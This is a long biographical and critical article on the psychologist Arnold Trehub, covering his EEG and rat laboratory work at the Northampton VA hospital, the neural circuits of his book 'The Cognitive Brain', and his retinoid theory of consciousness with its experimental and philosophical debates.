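# Arnold Trehub (1923–2017): his career and his theory of the brain and consciousness

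## Training and the hospital laboratory, 1923 to the mid-1970s

Arnold Trehub (1923–2017) was an American psychologist who spent most of his working life at a Veterans Administration (VA) hospital in western Massachusetts. He tried to explain what the brain does by proposing specific circuits, which are sets of nerve cells connected in a way that could carry out a task such as learning a pattern or calling up an image. His book *The Cognitive Brain* (MIT Press, 1991) joined these proposals into a single model covering vision, imagery and the meaning of words. He later argued that one part of the model, the retinoid system, is the basis of consciousness. The retinoid system is a proposed set of layers of nerve cells that briefly hold a spatial pattern and together represent the space around the body.

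He came to these questions from clinical psychology. A native of Malden, Massachusetts, he broke off his undergraduate studies in 1943 to enlist in the U.S. Army Air Forces. According to *Arnold Trehub*, a biographical note on Edge, an online science forum to which he contributed, he served in the Pacific as a radio technician for B-29 bombers, including the Enola Gay and Bockscar, which dropped the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He earned his BA at Northeastern University and his PhD in clinical psychology at Boston University.

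The dates of his posts come from a short reference entry, *Trehub, Arnold*. He worked as a research psychologist at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in 1953–54, then moved west to the Northampton VA hospital as coordinator of research and director of its Psychology Research Laboratory. He stayed until 1982. The hospital is in Leeds, a village within Northampton, so accounts of him use either name. From 1972 he was also adjunct professor of psychology at the University of Massachusetts in Amherst, where he had lived since 1954. He was already serving on a thesis committee at the university in 1967. He died on 3 April 2017.

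### The brain-wave clinic and the rat laboratory

After the Second World War, the VA hospitals trained a large share of America's clinical psychologists, partly by paying graduate students to work there. At Northampton, some of those students worked in a clinic that Trehub ran, which used the electroencephalogram (EEG).

An EEG measures the electrical activity of neurons, the working cells of the brain. A neuron takes in signals from other neurons, and when the combined input is strong enough it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down its output fibre. At the end of the fibre the pulse reaches a synapse, the junction where one neuron acts on the next, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses can strengthen or weaken with use, and most theories of learning, including Trehub's, locate memory in those changes.

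In an EEG, electrodes on the scalp pick up the faint combined voltage of large numbers of neurons active together, rather than the activity of single cells, and the machine draws it as a wavy line. The line shows changes within a fraction of a second but gives only a vague idea of where in the brain they began. During an epileptic seizure, large groups of neurons discharge in step, and abnormal waves often appear between seizures as well, so the EEG became a standard test for epilepsy, which made up most of the clinic's work.

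The fullest description of Trehub in these years comes from Jaak Panksepp, who later became known for his research on emotion in animals. Panksepp entered the University of Massachusetts in the mid-1960s to train as a clinical psychologist, and a VA traineeship took him to the hospital several days a week. In a 2010 interview with the American Journal of Play, *Science of the Brain as a Gateway to Understanding Play*, he recalled that Trehub ran the EEG clinic as a service to the hospital but that "his heart was in the research". Trehub studied how rats' brains handle vision in a separate laboratory, which Panksepp described as well funded and well equipped. He was therefore already working on the subject of most of his book a decade before he published his first circuits.

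Panksepp told the story of their first serious conversation at least three times, and the versions differ. In 2010 he said that when Trehub asked whether he had a scientific question of his own, he named the newly discovered effects of electrical reward in the brain. He gave Weintraub (2012) much the same account in *Jaak Panksepp Pinned Down Humanity's 7 Primal Emotions*. In a 2013 profile in Washington State Magazine, he instead tells Trehub that he is interested in emotion, and Trehub replies, "Well, just do it," which Panksepp called the best advice of his career. He took this to mean that the laboratory had the resources and that Trehub would not obstruct a student whose interests differed from his own. The laboratory had rooms full of surplus relays, transistors and vacuum tubes. Its technician, a war veteran who had never finished high school and had learned surgery second-hand, taught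 Panksepp to place an electrode precisely in a rat's brain.

These memories are more than forty years old, and Panksepp had spent his whole career since then studying emotion, so it would be natural for the word to slip into his account of how that career began. His master's thesis, *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior* (Panksepp, 1967), settles part of the matter. In it he thanks Trehub for serving on his committee and for lending his facilities for the first experiment, which was about electrical reward.

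Panksepp's experiment gives a fair idea of what a student could attempt there. James Olds and Peter Milner had found in 1954 that a rat will press a lever repeatedly if each press sends a small current into certain parts of its brain. An animal working for food slows down as it fills up, but animals working for current did not seem to, and Panksepp wanted to know whether a full stomach would make any difference to them. He developed a swivel that let a rat move about freely while attached to both a stimulating wire and a feeding tube. He then fitted each of four rats with a stomach tube and an electrode aimed at the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger. Each press of the lever delivered 0.3 seconds of electrical pulses. In the test sessions, every fifth press also pumped about 0.065 millilitres of water, a commercial milk formula or a strong sugar solution into the stomach.

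Two of the four rats began to take breaks, one after 22 millilitres of milk and the other after only 9, though between breaks they pressed as fast as before. The other two kept pressing without breaks. After one of these had drunk 59 millilitres of sugar solution and gained 21 per cent in weight, Panksepp ended the session in the hope of saving it, but it was dead the next morning.

Forty-five years later, Panksepp told Weintraub that he had left a rat in the apparatus while he went to lunch and returned to find that it had died because it kept seeking the current. This may have been a different rat. If it was the same one, the story had become more dramatic over time and left out the two rats that did slow down. Either way, the thesis directly confirms that Trehub, as director, let a first-year student use his equipment for a project outside Trehub's own field.

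Jay Trowill, a psychobiologist newly arrived at the university, supervised the thesis day to day. Rankless' *Arnold Trehub*, a profile that software compiled from a database of publications, lists both Trowill and Panksepp among Trehub's co-authors, so some joint work was apparently published. The profile also assigns 17 of Trehub's 27 papers to cognitive neuroscience and three to clinical psychology. Such automatic sorting is rough, but the proportions match Panksepp's recollection of Trehub's priorities.

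### Flicker, arousal and attention

Trehub's own publications of the 1960s began with topics close to clinical work. In 1962 he and Heilizer published "Comments on the testing of combined results" in the Journal of Clinical Psychology. The paper discussed what to conclude from several small sets of results when few of them are convincing alone, a statistical problem that would have been familiar to anyone doing research on a hospital ward.

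Three years later he was writing for a different readership. "Spontaneous slow modulation of flicker-evoked response in human brain" appeared in 1965 in Electroencephalography and Clinical Neurophysiology, a journal for specialists in brain recording. When a person looks at a light flickering sixteen times a second, the visual areas at the back of the brain produce a rhythm at the same rate. The rhythm is small and lies buried in everything else that the scalp electrodes pick up. A narrow electrical filter can recover it by blocking all frequencies except those close to sixteen cycles a second, much as a radio receiver is tuned to one station. (For a man who had looked after the radios of bombers, this must have been familiar ground.)

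Isgur's master's thesis, *Cortical evoked responses and detection efficiency in man* (University of Massachusetts, 1969), which Trehub advised, cites the 1965 paper for the finding that the filtered signal from the back of the head is stronger when a light flickers at the filter's own frequency than when it flickers at another rate or there is no light. This makes the method usable, because it shows that the signal measures a response to the light and not just the brain's background activity. The title of Trehub's paper indicates that this response also rises and falls slowly because of changes within the person, even when the stimulus stays the same.

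Isgur wanted to know what such changes mean. Haider, Spong and Lindsley had reported in Science in 1964 that during a watch-keeping task of about ninety minutes, people missed more and more signals while the brain's responses to flashes grew smaller. They concluded that the size of the response follows attention. But people get drowsy over ninety minutes, and Isgur thought drowsiness alone could reduce both detection and the size of the response, even if the response had nothing to do with moment-to-moment changes in attention.

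To separate the two, Isgur shortened most of the sessions to thirty minutes and made the task much harder. The subject lay on a cot in a soundproof room with a fibre-optic tube a centimetre from his closed left eyelid, through which a light flickered sixteen times a second. At irregular intervals the light dimmed slightly for five seconds, and the subject had one second from the start of the dimming to press a button. Isgur chose an amount of dimming that each subject noticed on some trials and missed on others, so that even a small lapse of attention could make him miss it. The filter gave a running measure of the brain's response, whereas the usual method, a computer that averaged many responses over a longer period, would have smoothed out the fluctuations Isgur was studying. As a check, he compared the two methods over eight stretches of 25 seconds, and they agreed well, with a correlation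 of 0.81.

The two subjects, the laboratory technician and Isgur himself, had six sessions each. On days when a man's average response was larger, he also detected more signals, with correlations across sessions between 0.85 and 0.96. On the worst days, the subjects said they thought they had slept through part of the session.

Within sessions the picture was muddier, and here Isgur drew on the 1962 paper. For each man he calculated 24 correlations between the brain response and the rate of detection, four ways of measuring the response in each of six sessions. Only five of the technician's 24 reached the usual standard of statistical significance. All 24 were positive, however, and that is hard to put down to luck. If there were no relation at all, each correlation would be as likely to come out negative as positive, and the chance of six positive sessions out of six on any one measure would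 be

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent.

Weak results that all point the same way can thus be stronger evidence together than any of them is alone. Isgur's own data did not fit this pattern, though, because 18 of his 24 correlations were negative.

Isgur's last analysis, the most important for his question, covered every case in which a detected signal came directly before or after a missed one. He compared the brain responses just before each signal. If the response followed attention from moment to moment, the two responses should have differed. In nearly all the comparisons they did not, and Isgur concluded that the size of the response reflects how awake a person is over the long run, not where his attention is at a given instant.

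Two men are a small basis for these conclusions, and both were insiders who knew what the experiment was about. Each correlation across sessions depends on only six points. The negative finding is weaker still, since a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect, and on one measure three of the technician's six sessions did show a difference in the expected direction. The thesis does establish that the earlier study had not separated attention from drowsiness, and that anyone who wanted to measure attention from scalp recordings would have to do so.

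The strength of an EEG rhythm is a sum over a vast number of neurons, and very different arrangements of cells could produce the same sum. A recording can therefore show that the brain's response to a light has halved without showing which connections are responsible or what they were doing. Decades after Trehub's laboratory work, *External Drive to Inhibitory Cells Induces Alternating Episodes* (2012) still described the mechanisms behind the irregular rise and fall of EEG rhythms as poorly understood. The paper investigated them by simulating a network of cells that excite and inhibit one another, and the network switched between strong and weak rhythms much as EEG recordings do.

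Trehub also turned to model networks, but he wanted to explain what the brain accomplishes, such as recognising a face seen once before or picturing it after it has gone, rather than just a feature of the recording. To do that, he needed to specify the neurons and synapses himself. How far the flicker work pushed him in this direction can only be inferred. His rat laboratory had studied vision since at least the mid-1960s, and he may have had the larger question in mind all along. By the mid-1970s he had done two decades of hospital research and had an affiliation with a university a few miles away. In 1977 he began to publish circuit designs for a brain that learns and sees.

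## Circuits for learning, imagery and space, 1977 to 1991

Trehub published his first circuits in the Journal of Theoretical Biology in 1977. Laetus in Praesens' *Strategic Challenge of Polysensorial Knowledge* gives the paper's full title as "Neuronal Models for Cognitive Processes: networks for learning, perception and imagination". The subtitle indicates that he wanted networks of model neurons that could learn a pattern, perceive it, and picture it when it was no longer there. In the abstract of his 2007 article, listed on PhilPeople, he traced the retinoid system to this 1977 work and to his work of 1991.

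Trehub set out his full theory in *The Cognitive Brain* (1991). Most neural models of the time dealt with one narrow ability, such as recognising visual patterns, whereas his single model extended to depth perception, planning and motivation. In his own assessment, published about a decade later in *How The Human Brain Models The World*, it was the first "biologically credible large-scale neuronal model" of how people represent the world around them and invent other worlds.

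The book's sixteen chapters start with the properties of single neurons and add one circuit at a time. Later chapters cover harder tasks: learning standard visual patterns, then objects whose shapes vary naturally, then learning without a teacher in a complex environment, then following a story. Trehub tested his designs by computer simulation. In such simulations, the modeller specifies the cells, their connections and a rule for changing the synapses, then feeds in a pattern and checks the output. A program with a missing step will usually fail, so simulation can expose gaps that go unnoticed in a theory written in words. But a successful run shows only that a circuit of that design could do the task, and other designs might do it equally well. Trehub therefore also needed evidence from real brains, and the book has chapters on visual illusions and on experimental and clinical findings.

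Reviewers responded favorably to Trehub's book. The trade service Book News thought general readers could follow it. *Getting the ghost out of the machine*, a review in the journal Psyche by Costa (1994) of the University of São Paulo's physics institute in São Carlos, called the book "comprehensive and enlightened." Costa thought it deserved more attention than it had received in the three years since its publication.

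### The synaptic matrix

The third chapter describes the synaptic matrix, Trehub's circuit for lasting memory. The matrix learns a pattern by changing synapses, recognises the pattern later by finding the cell that matches it best, and recalls it as an image when that cell becomes active.

A toy version shows how one circuit can do all this. It has a square of nine light-sensitive spots, numbered 1 to 9 in rows from the top left, and two memory cells, V and H, each with a synapse from every spot. The learning rule is not Trehub's own formula but a simpler one that keeps the arithmetic easy. Every synapse starts at a strength of 0.1 and rises to 1 if its spot is lit while its memory cell is firing.

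Next, a vertical bar lights spots 2, 5 and 8 while cell V is firing. V's synapses from those three spots rise to 1 and its other six stay at 0.1, so V has learned the vertical bar. A horizontal bar then lights spots 4, 5 and 6 while cell H is firing, and H learns that pattern in the same way.

Next comes a damaged vertical bar that lights only spots 2 and 5. Each memory cell adds up the strengths of its synapses from the lit spots:

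V: 1 + 1 = 2

H: 0.1 + 1 = 1.1

V has the larger total, so it fires, and the circuit has recognised the bar from two thirds of it. For recall, the circuit also needs connections from the memory cells back to the sheet on which patterns appear. If learning strengthened V's return connections to positions 2, 5 and 8, V's firing will light all three, including the one that was missing. If another part of the brain sets off V while the eyes are closed, the bar appears on the sheet with nothing there to see, which is what Trehub meant by an image.

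In this arrangement, a person who lost the memory cell to brain damage could neither recognise the bar nor picture it. Damage to only the incoming or only the return connections would spare one of the two abilities.

Simple addition fails when one pattern contains another. Suppose a third cell, T, has learned the letter T, which lights spots 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. A complete vertical bar now gives both V and T a total of 3, so neither cell has the higher total. A working circuit needs some correction, such as dividing each total by the square root of the number of synapses the cell has strengthened. The bar then gives V 3/√3, or about 1.73, and T only 3/√5, or about 1.34. The full letter gives V about 1.85 and T about 2.24, so each pattern now produces the higher score in its own cell.

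The circuit can also misclassify a pattern that has shifted position, and this weakness is harder to repair. If the vertical bar moves one column to the left, it lights spots 1, 4 and 7. By simple addition V now scores 0.3 and H scores 1.2, so the circuit classifies the bar as horizontal. Dividing by the square root doesn't correct the error, because V and H have strengthened the same number of synapses. A memory that compares patterns spot by spot therefore needs another mechanism to move the pattern into the right position first. The book's fourth chapter describes a mechanism that can hold a pattern and move it.

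### The retinoid

Human vision is sharp only in the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina. People take in a scene by pointing the fovea at one part after another, so they see each part with the same cells. Yet they see one stable scene, so the brain must somehow arrange the separate views side by side.

Trehub proposed that it does so on sheets of neurons laid out like the retina, with neighbouring points of the image exciting neighbouring cells. Each cell is an autaptic neuron, which has a synapse onto itself, so once triggered it re-excites itself and keeps firing for a while after the input stops. Peter Hankins, a blogger on the philosophy of mind, discussed the design in Conscious Entities' *Retinoid Consciousness*. Answering questions in the comments, Trehub explained that the retinoid holds patterns for a short time and the synaptic matrices store them for the long term. An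 image from a matrix can then enter the retinoid and become part of the scene.

In a row of such cells, each cell might stand for one degree of the visual field, with cell 0 straight ahead. When a person looks at a door handle, the handle excites cell 0. If the eyes then turn ten degrees to the right, to a light switch, the image of the switch falls on the centre of the retina, where the image of the handle was. Without a correction, the switch would land on top of the handle in the row too. But if the row shifts its stored pattern ten cells to the left as the eyes turn, the handle moves to cell −10 and the switch takes cell 0. The two are then the right distance apart, although the eye never saw both sharply at once. The correction depends on an accurate signal of how far the eyes have moved, and an error of three degrees in that signal would put the handle three degrees out of place.

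One sheet represents only horizontal and vertical position. To represent depth, Trehub stacked the sheets, which he called Z-planes, so that activity in each one represents things at a different distance. In a 2011 comment on Conscious Entities, he compared the resulting space to a hologram. Both are three-dimensional, but the comparison can mislead about storage, because each part of a hologram carries information about the whole scene, while each place in the retinoid has its own cells.

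Trehub held that the Z-planes are innate. He argued that the senses register events only where they touch the body, at the retina or the skin, and that none of them detects the surrounding space itself. The brain must therefore already have a space in which to place sensory information. A commenter named Richard replied that people also learn about space by moving through it and by watching other things move. Trehub's premise shows that the brain has to construct its picture of space, but leaves open how much of the machinery is present at birth and how much develops through a child's experience of reaching and crawling.

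He meant this space to serve hearing, touch and smell as well as sight. According to Laetus in Praesens, one of his readers, Robert Daoust, suggested instead that each sense might have its own equivalent, with an "auditoroid system" for hearing and an "olfactoroid system" for smell. The brain would still need a way to align these separate spaces, since we hear and see a barking dog in the same place. A single shared space avoids that problem.

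Trehub also used the design to explain the phi phenomenon, an illusion in which one dot flashes and goes out, a second flashes nearby after a gap of roughly 30 to 200 milliseconds, and people see a single dot move from the first place to the second. His explanation relies on the heuristic self-locus, a movable spot of extra excitation that acts as attention in the retinoid. It goes to the first dot, and when the second appears, it travels there across the cells in between, adding its excitation to what is left of the first dot's. In his account, people see movement because a track of raised activity crosses the retinoid.

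That explains why anything appears in the empty gap, but the timing is harder to account for. The spot cannot start moving until the second dot has flashed, and by then the second dot should already have excited its own cells. People should therefore see the second dot first and the movement towards it afterwards, unless some further delay affects when they see the dot.

Hankins doubted that a brain needs an inner model for perception. He asked why a brain that can work out what to do with a model could not deal with reality directly, which would remove a stage where errors can creep in. He also found it odd that the process of perceiving a shape should have that shape. But he largely answered these objections himself. Many illusions arise because the brain fills in missing parts of a scene with guesses that we take as fact, so it evidently does build models, and the visual pathways preserve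 the layout of the retina remarkably well. He concluded that research had not confirmed the retinoid specifically, but that as a theory of perception it was "not easily dismissed".

Trehub cited a 1978 study by Bisiach and Luzzati as clinical support. It looked at patients with damage towards the back of the right side of the brain. A post in the PhilPapers forum thread *The 'Explanatory Gap'* quotes his summary. The patients imagined standing in the main square of Milan, which they knew well, facing the cathedral. They described more details on the right of the imagined view than on the left, and often omitted prominent features on the left. When they imagined facing the other way, they described the details they had omitted, now on their right, and ignored the ones they had reported.

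The patients still remembered both halves of the square, but whatever view they imagined was missing its left side. This fits Trehub's division between a lasting store and a temporary display arranged around the viewer, and it is hard to explain if a mental picture is just a list of remembered facts. It is weaker evidence for the retinoid in particular, because any theory in which the brain lays out imagined scenes from the viewer's position predicts much the same result. So does the idea that the patients could no longer direct attention to the left. The study provides no evidence on whether the cells involved excite themselves.

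### Do cortical neurons keep themselves firing?

That question matters because Trehub built the sheets from autaptic neurons, which connect to themselves. These self-connections, called autapses, do exist. Bekkers (2020), in *Autaptic Cultures*, describes them as "comparatively rare" in living animals but surprisingly common among neurons grown in a dish, where researchers use them as a convenient way to study how synapses work. Their frequency also depends on cell type. In the cortex, the brain's outer layer, anatomists have found them on basket cells, which inhibit the neurons they contact. An autapse on an inhibitory cell tends to quieten that cell after it fires, the opposite of what the retinoid requires.

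An autapse of the right kind must also have the right strength to hold a cell's activity steady. Suppose that the activity is multiplied at each moment by w, the strength of the cell's feedback, so that after n moments it is wⁿ times its starting level. If w is 0.9, about 35 per cent of the activity remains after ten moments, and if w is 1.1, the activity has grown to about 2.6 times its starting level and is still rising. It stays steady only if w is exactly 1. This is less of a problem for Trehub's theory than for one that requires exact, lasting storage. He wanted retinoid cells to hold a pattern briefly and then let it fade, which they would do with a feedback strength a little below 1.

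Trehub's theory could also work without literal autapses. Two neurons that excite each other, or a larger group, can keep a signal going in much the same way, so sheets built from these small loops could still hold, shift and combine patterns. But the theory would then lose one of its more checkable claims, because anatomists would no longer know which kind of cell to look for. Research on autapses shows that the self-exciting cell Trehub proposed is biologically possible, but not that the cortex contains sheets of such cells or uses them to hold a map of the surrounding space.

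### The semantic network and the frame problem

The sixth chapter moves from seeing things to knowing facts about them. When a person sees a dog, a group of neurons that serves as the brain's token for "dog" fires. A semantic network links such tokens into propositions such as "dogs bark" and draws inferences from them.

Hankins thought this part of the theory failed because of the frame problem. The problem was originally how a reasoning program can tell what stays the same after an action without checking every fact it holds. The wider version is how any mind finds the few things that matter among everything it knows or could infer. People have endless beliefs they have never put into words. Hankins's example was that Julius Caesar never wore a top hat, a belief that someone watching a play in supposedly authentic costume would use instantly. A brain could not store all such beliefs one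 by one. Even with a limited stock, he argued, updating them and working out their consequences would soon become impossible.

Trehub replied that the brain stores only a limited number of propositions, and that the network produces the rest "on the fly" when a question requires them. He referred readers to two passages of the chapter, "Defining a Subject" and "Inferring a Subject". As an illustration, suppose a person knows 1,000 kinds of bird and 20 facts that hold for all birds. Storing every fact for every kind would take 20,000 propositions. Storing "this is a bird" once for each kind, and the 20 facts once for birds in general, would take 1,020. The network could then infer in two steps that a wren has feathers, even if it was never given that fact.

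Hankins was not satisfied and shifted his objection from storage to relevance. Suppose the system meets a bear and holds the proposition that a square has four sides. It can infer that if the bear is a square, it has four sides, and therefore fewer than five, fewer than six, and so on without end. Each inference is valid but useless, and the system has to respond to the bear before it can finish making them.

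Trehub answered that meeting a bear activates everything the person has learned about bears at once, rather than one item at a time, and that the person's motives and situation determine which inferences guide behaviour. Someone who sees a caged bear in a zoo may stay to admire it, while someone who meets a grizzly in a national park may run. He cited the book's ninth chapter on the role of motives. Hankins replied that this described sensible behaviour without showing how the network produces it. The useless inferences in his example all involved bears too, and he asked what would make the network ignore them.

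Another commenter, John, proposed a way to avoid the frame problem that relied less on propositions. He wrote that a system that moves objects around in a model of a garden does not have the problem, because whatever it does not move stays where it is. Hankins accepted this but thought it helped little, since a brain has to cope with the real world as well as its own model. John's suggestion suits the retinoid, which is a spatial model of that kind, better than it suits the semantic network.

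Trehub's argument about storage was stronger than Hankins's. Activating only what a person has learned about bears would also keep most facts about squares out of the way. His reply is weakest on Hankins's first case. Trehub's network answers questions put to it, but a theatregoer who sees Caesar in a top hat notices that the hat is wrong without being asked. To explain that, Trehub would have needed a mechanism that picks out the relevant fact before anyone asks about it, and neither of his replies to Hankins describes one.

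## The retinoid theory of consciousness, 1991 to 2013

For about ten years after *The Cognitive Brain*, Trehub continued to describe his circuits as an explanation of how people model the world. He did not mention consciousness in the statement he wrote for Edge near the end of that period. In 2007 he published "Space, self, and the theater of consciousness" in the journal *Consciousness and Cognition*. In it he kept the same circuits but added the claim that activity in the retinoid, arranged around a point that represents the self, is conscious experience.

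Trehub built on this claim in three later works. He wrote "Evolution's gift" (2011) for a special issue of the Journal of Cosmology, and said in a comment on The Brains Blog's *the science and philosophy of consciousness* that the physicist Roger Penrose had invited him to do so. "Where am I? Redux" (2013) applied the theory to out-of-body experience. PhilPeople lists the third work, "A foundation for the scientific study of consciousness" (2013), as an edited book from Cambridge University Press. It is almost certainly a chapter in *The Unity of Mind, Brain and World* (2013), which Pereira and Lehmann edited for the same press and to which Trehub contributed.

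The "theater" in the 2007 title refers to an old dispute. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked what he called the Cartesian theater, the idea that the brain has one place where everything comes together and becomes conscious. The neuroscientist Eric Thomson questioned the attack on The Brains Blog in *There is no place in the brain where it all comes together?*, and Trehub suggested in the discussion that people had not taken the theater seriously because, until recently, nobody had proposed neurons that could serve as its stage.

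### From surrounding space to consciousness

The argument starts from the premise Trehub had used to defend innate Z-planes, that no sense organ detects the space around the body. The organs of balance in the inner ear are the most awkward case for him because, although they don't detect the surrounding space either, they respond to gravity and head movements. *The vestibular system* (2014), a review of research on these organs, concluded that their signals probably contribute to people's sense of where their bodies are. The premise is still true as he worded it, but the brain may get its sense of up and down partly from a sense organ.

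His second premise is that people experience themselves at the centre of a space. *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (2013) independently describes the same feature. Whatever a person senses seems near or far, to the left or right, relative to roughly a single point. Even a light touch that feels as though it is in the finger is experienced from about where the eyes are, including in complete darkness. This evidence comes from introspection, and readers can check it against their own experience.

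If people experience such a space and the senses do not provide it, the brain must supply it, whether or not the space is complete at birth.

The last step, unlike the earlier ones, is a definition. Trehub held that a person is conscious if and only if the brain represents something somewhere in relation to the self-locus. The self-locus, which he wrote I! and also called the core self, is the fixed point of origin of retinoid space. He defined subjectivity as having a brain representation of a surrounding space with oneself at its origin. He used the label C1 for the most primitive level of consciousness, the bare sense of being present in a space. The earlier steps do not show that a self-centred map must be conscious. Trehub made the two identical by definition, and that definition has to be justified by what it helps to explain.

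There is reason to doubt this. *For-me-ness* (2026), an essay on whether experience has a built-in feeling of being one's own, draws on research that describes perception and action in body-centred terms, and holds that organisms do much of this encoding without consciousness. Trehub could reply that these unconscious maps lie outside the retinoid, but he would then need a way to identify the retinoid without already knowing which activity is conscious. *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological and physiological processes* (2015) calls his model very important but points out that he did not specify which brain areas are involved, or at what stage of visual processing the three-dimensional picture forms and becomes conscious. The paper proposes the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, as the site.

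The best clinical clue comes from Bisiach and Luzzati's neglect patients, who left out the left side of an imagined square whichever way they imagined facing. Trehub's 2007 summary, quoted in *The 'Explanatory Gap'*, places the damage where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet on the right side of the brain. *The vestibular system* links a nearby region, the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, with imagining a scene from another viewpoint. The patients' omissions tie conscious imagery to a self-centred space, but they don't show that the space and consciousness are the same thing.

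A commenter named Tom raised a different difficulty on Conscious Entities, writing that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger allows for "oceanic" experiences in which a person has no sense of being a self. Trehub answered that the core self is only a point of origin, and that this point must exist before a person can have the fuller picture of himself that Metzinger calls the phenomenal self-model. He had made the same claim in a short commentary in 2009. Given this distinction, reports of losing one's sense of identity don't count against the theory, but a state in which someone was conscious and had no viewpoint would.

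### How the brain marks a belief

I! has a second job, which Trehub had already given it in the 1991 book. The semantic network can hold sentence-like propositions that a person does not accept, so the brain needs some way to mark the ones he does. Trehub proposed that a proposition is a belief when its neurons have a synaptic link to the token for I! and the two fire together. His example in the 2007 paper is someone who can read English but not Sanskrit. For each language there are three propositions: that the person can read it, that this statement is true, and that it is false. The table has I! wherever a proposition is linked to that token:

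| Language | He can read it | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I! | I! | no mark |
| Sanskrit | no mark | no mark | I! |

The person believes that he can read English, believes that the statement saying so is true, and does not believe that it is false. For Sanskrit, the only mark is in the last column, which means he believes the statement is false.

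The last two columns are needed because a missing I! shows only that a belief is absent. Someone who had never wondered whether he could read Sanskrit would have no mark anywhere in that row. The mark in the last column distinguishes rejecting a statement from having no opinion about it.

Hankins took the marks for truth values. Trehub said that they recorded only whether the person thought each statement was true or false, and that truth values exist only in abstract formal systems. Hankins replied that a list of explicit propositions marked yes or no is a formal system. Another commenter thought the marks were pointless, since a brain can safely assume that it believes any information it contains. But people remember rumours, the plots of novels and opinions they think are wrong, so some such marks seem necessary.

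Hankins's more serious complaint was that a mark cannot turn a sentence into a belief. He could flag sentences on a sheet of paper without anyone coming to believe them, and he saw no reason why a flag for "mine" should create a sense of self when a flag for "Fred's" would not. Trehub answered that when a person sincerely believes the sun will rise tomorrow, "meaning it" consists of the link between I! and that proposition, and he asked what other brain marker would be more credible. He did not explain in this reply what the link does. The mark would begin to look like belief if marked propositions guided a person's actions and unmarked ones did not, but Trehub's notation alone does not establish that difference.

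### The moving self-locus

The heuristic self-locus, which functions as attention, is a movable copy of I!. Thomson asked Trehub about Dennett's favourite version of the apparent motion illusion, in which a red dot flashes first and a green dot second, and people are supposed to see the dot change colour on the way. Trehub explained apparent motion as the movement of this copy from the first dot to the second. Dennett argued that no experiment could establish whether people really see the colour change or only remember having seen it.

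Trehub doubted there was much to explain. He had watched a green dot followed by a red one and could not tell where the colour changed. He suspected that people who had to answer chose the midpoint as the safest guess. Thomson could not see the change of colour either, and he knew of no experiment that had tested whether people could tell the illusion from a dot that really moves and changes colour.

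Later in the discussion Trehub said that about the last 250 milliseconds of retinoid activity together determine what a person perceives. This bears on the timing problem in his account of the motion, because it would let the second dot and the track leading to it enter the same experience. He did not explain what sets the order in which events seem to happen within that period.

He gave a similar explanation of the flash-lag effect, in which a light flashed next to a moving disc seems to trail behind it. In Trehub's account, when a person follows the disc, the heuristic self-locus runs slightly ahead of it and prepares the cells there, which shifts the disc's apparent position forward. It does not do this for the flash. The faster the disc moves, the further ahead the self-locus runs and the larger the lag should be. The web demonstration that Thomson had linked to included a more general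 explanation, that the brain allows for its own delays by placing moving objects a little ahead. The brain could be doing this in the way Trehub described, so the size of the lag is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

In an out-of-body experience, a person seems to be outside his own body, often looking down at it. "Where am I? Redux" attributes recent experimental findings on such experiences to the properties of the self-locus. The retinoid also represents the outline of the body, so the body and the point of view are represented separately, though they normally coincide. If the represented body lay some distance from the self-locus, the person should seem to see his body from outside. The theory accommodates out-of-body experiences more easily than one in which the self simply is the body, but Trehub was fitting it to findings that others had already reported. He gave the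 heuristic self-locus other roles. He used its excursions to explain how a flat drawing in perspective can give an impression of depth, and he thought its role in the mechanism produced the sense of being the one who acts.

### Seeing more than is there

Trehub thought his strongest evidence was a visual effect he had studied since the 1980s. When a figure slides back and forth behind a narrow slit, only a thin slice of it shows at any moment, yet people can see the whole figure. Zöllner described the effect in 1862, and later researchers named it "seeing more than is there", or SMTT. Trehub and Alexander Pollatsek, a colleague in the university's psychology department, used it to test the retinoid directly in *Seeing-More-Than-is-There* (1986).

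They covered a computer screen with grey poster board that had a vertical slit one or two millimetres wide in the middle. The participant sat 58 centimetres away and looked at the centre of the slit while a triangle moved from side to side behind it, passing out of sight at each end. The triangle was about 7 millimetres high and between 8 and 19 millimetres wide. The participant adjusted its speed with a knob until the triangle looked as wide as it was high, then pressed a button. An Apple II+ recorded the setting.

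The task works because the triangle looks narrower the faster it moves. To make the widest triangle look as wide as it was tall, a participant had to reduce its apparent width to 0.7/1.9, or about 37 per cent, of its real width. For the narrowest triangle, the reduction was only to 0.7/0.8, or about 88 per cent.

In the retinoid model, each slice excites the cells that correspond to the slit. Motion-detecting neurons then shift the slice along the sheet to make room for the next. When the triangle moves faster, each slice excites its cells for less time, so they fire and pass the pattern on more slowly. The stored picture falls behind the real triangle, the slices land too close together, and the triangle looks narrow. A wider slit exposes more cells to direct stimulation. These fire faster than the others, so the triangle should look wider.

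The four participants were Trehub, Pollatsek and two graduate students who did not know the theory until they had finished. Each made 200 settings, half with each slit. The results of all four agreed with both predictions.

Two further experiments tested an assumption that the light in the room adds to the excitation of retinoid cells. If it does, the triangle should look wider in brighter light. Only one of the four participants, listed as AT and presumably Trehub himself, showed a significant effect. In the last experiment the triangle moved at a constant speed until the illusion broke down and the participant saw only what was really in the slit, a short line moving up and down above a stationary one. Trehub and Pollatsek predicted that the illusion would last longer in brighter light, although dimmer light made the figure stand out more clearly. The prediction held for all four participants.

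In the accounts Trehub later posted online, adapted from his 2007 and 2011 papers, the experimenter changes the triangle's height and participants adjust its speed to keep its width equal to its height. In the original 1986 experiment, the height was fixed. He may have been describing a later variant, but the posts don't give the number of participants, and their only measurement is the speed at which the whole triangle appears, about two cycles a second. He called the findings conclusive evidence that the brain constructs representations of the outside world, and compared the experiment's importance to that of the double-slit experiment in the physics of light.

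The brain very probably assembles the slices somewhere, unless the eye does it first. If the eyes follow the hidden figure, successive slices fall on neighbouring parts of the retina and build up a whole image there, which vision researchers call retinal painting. Trehub and Pollatsek told participants to keep looking at the centre of the slit, but describe no equipment for checking that participants did so.

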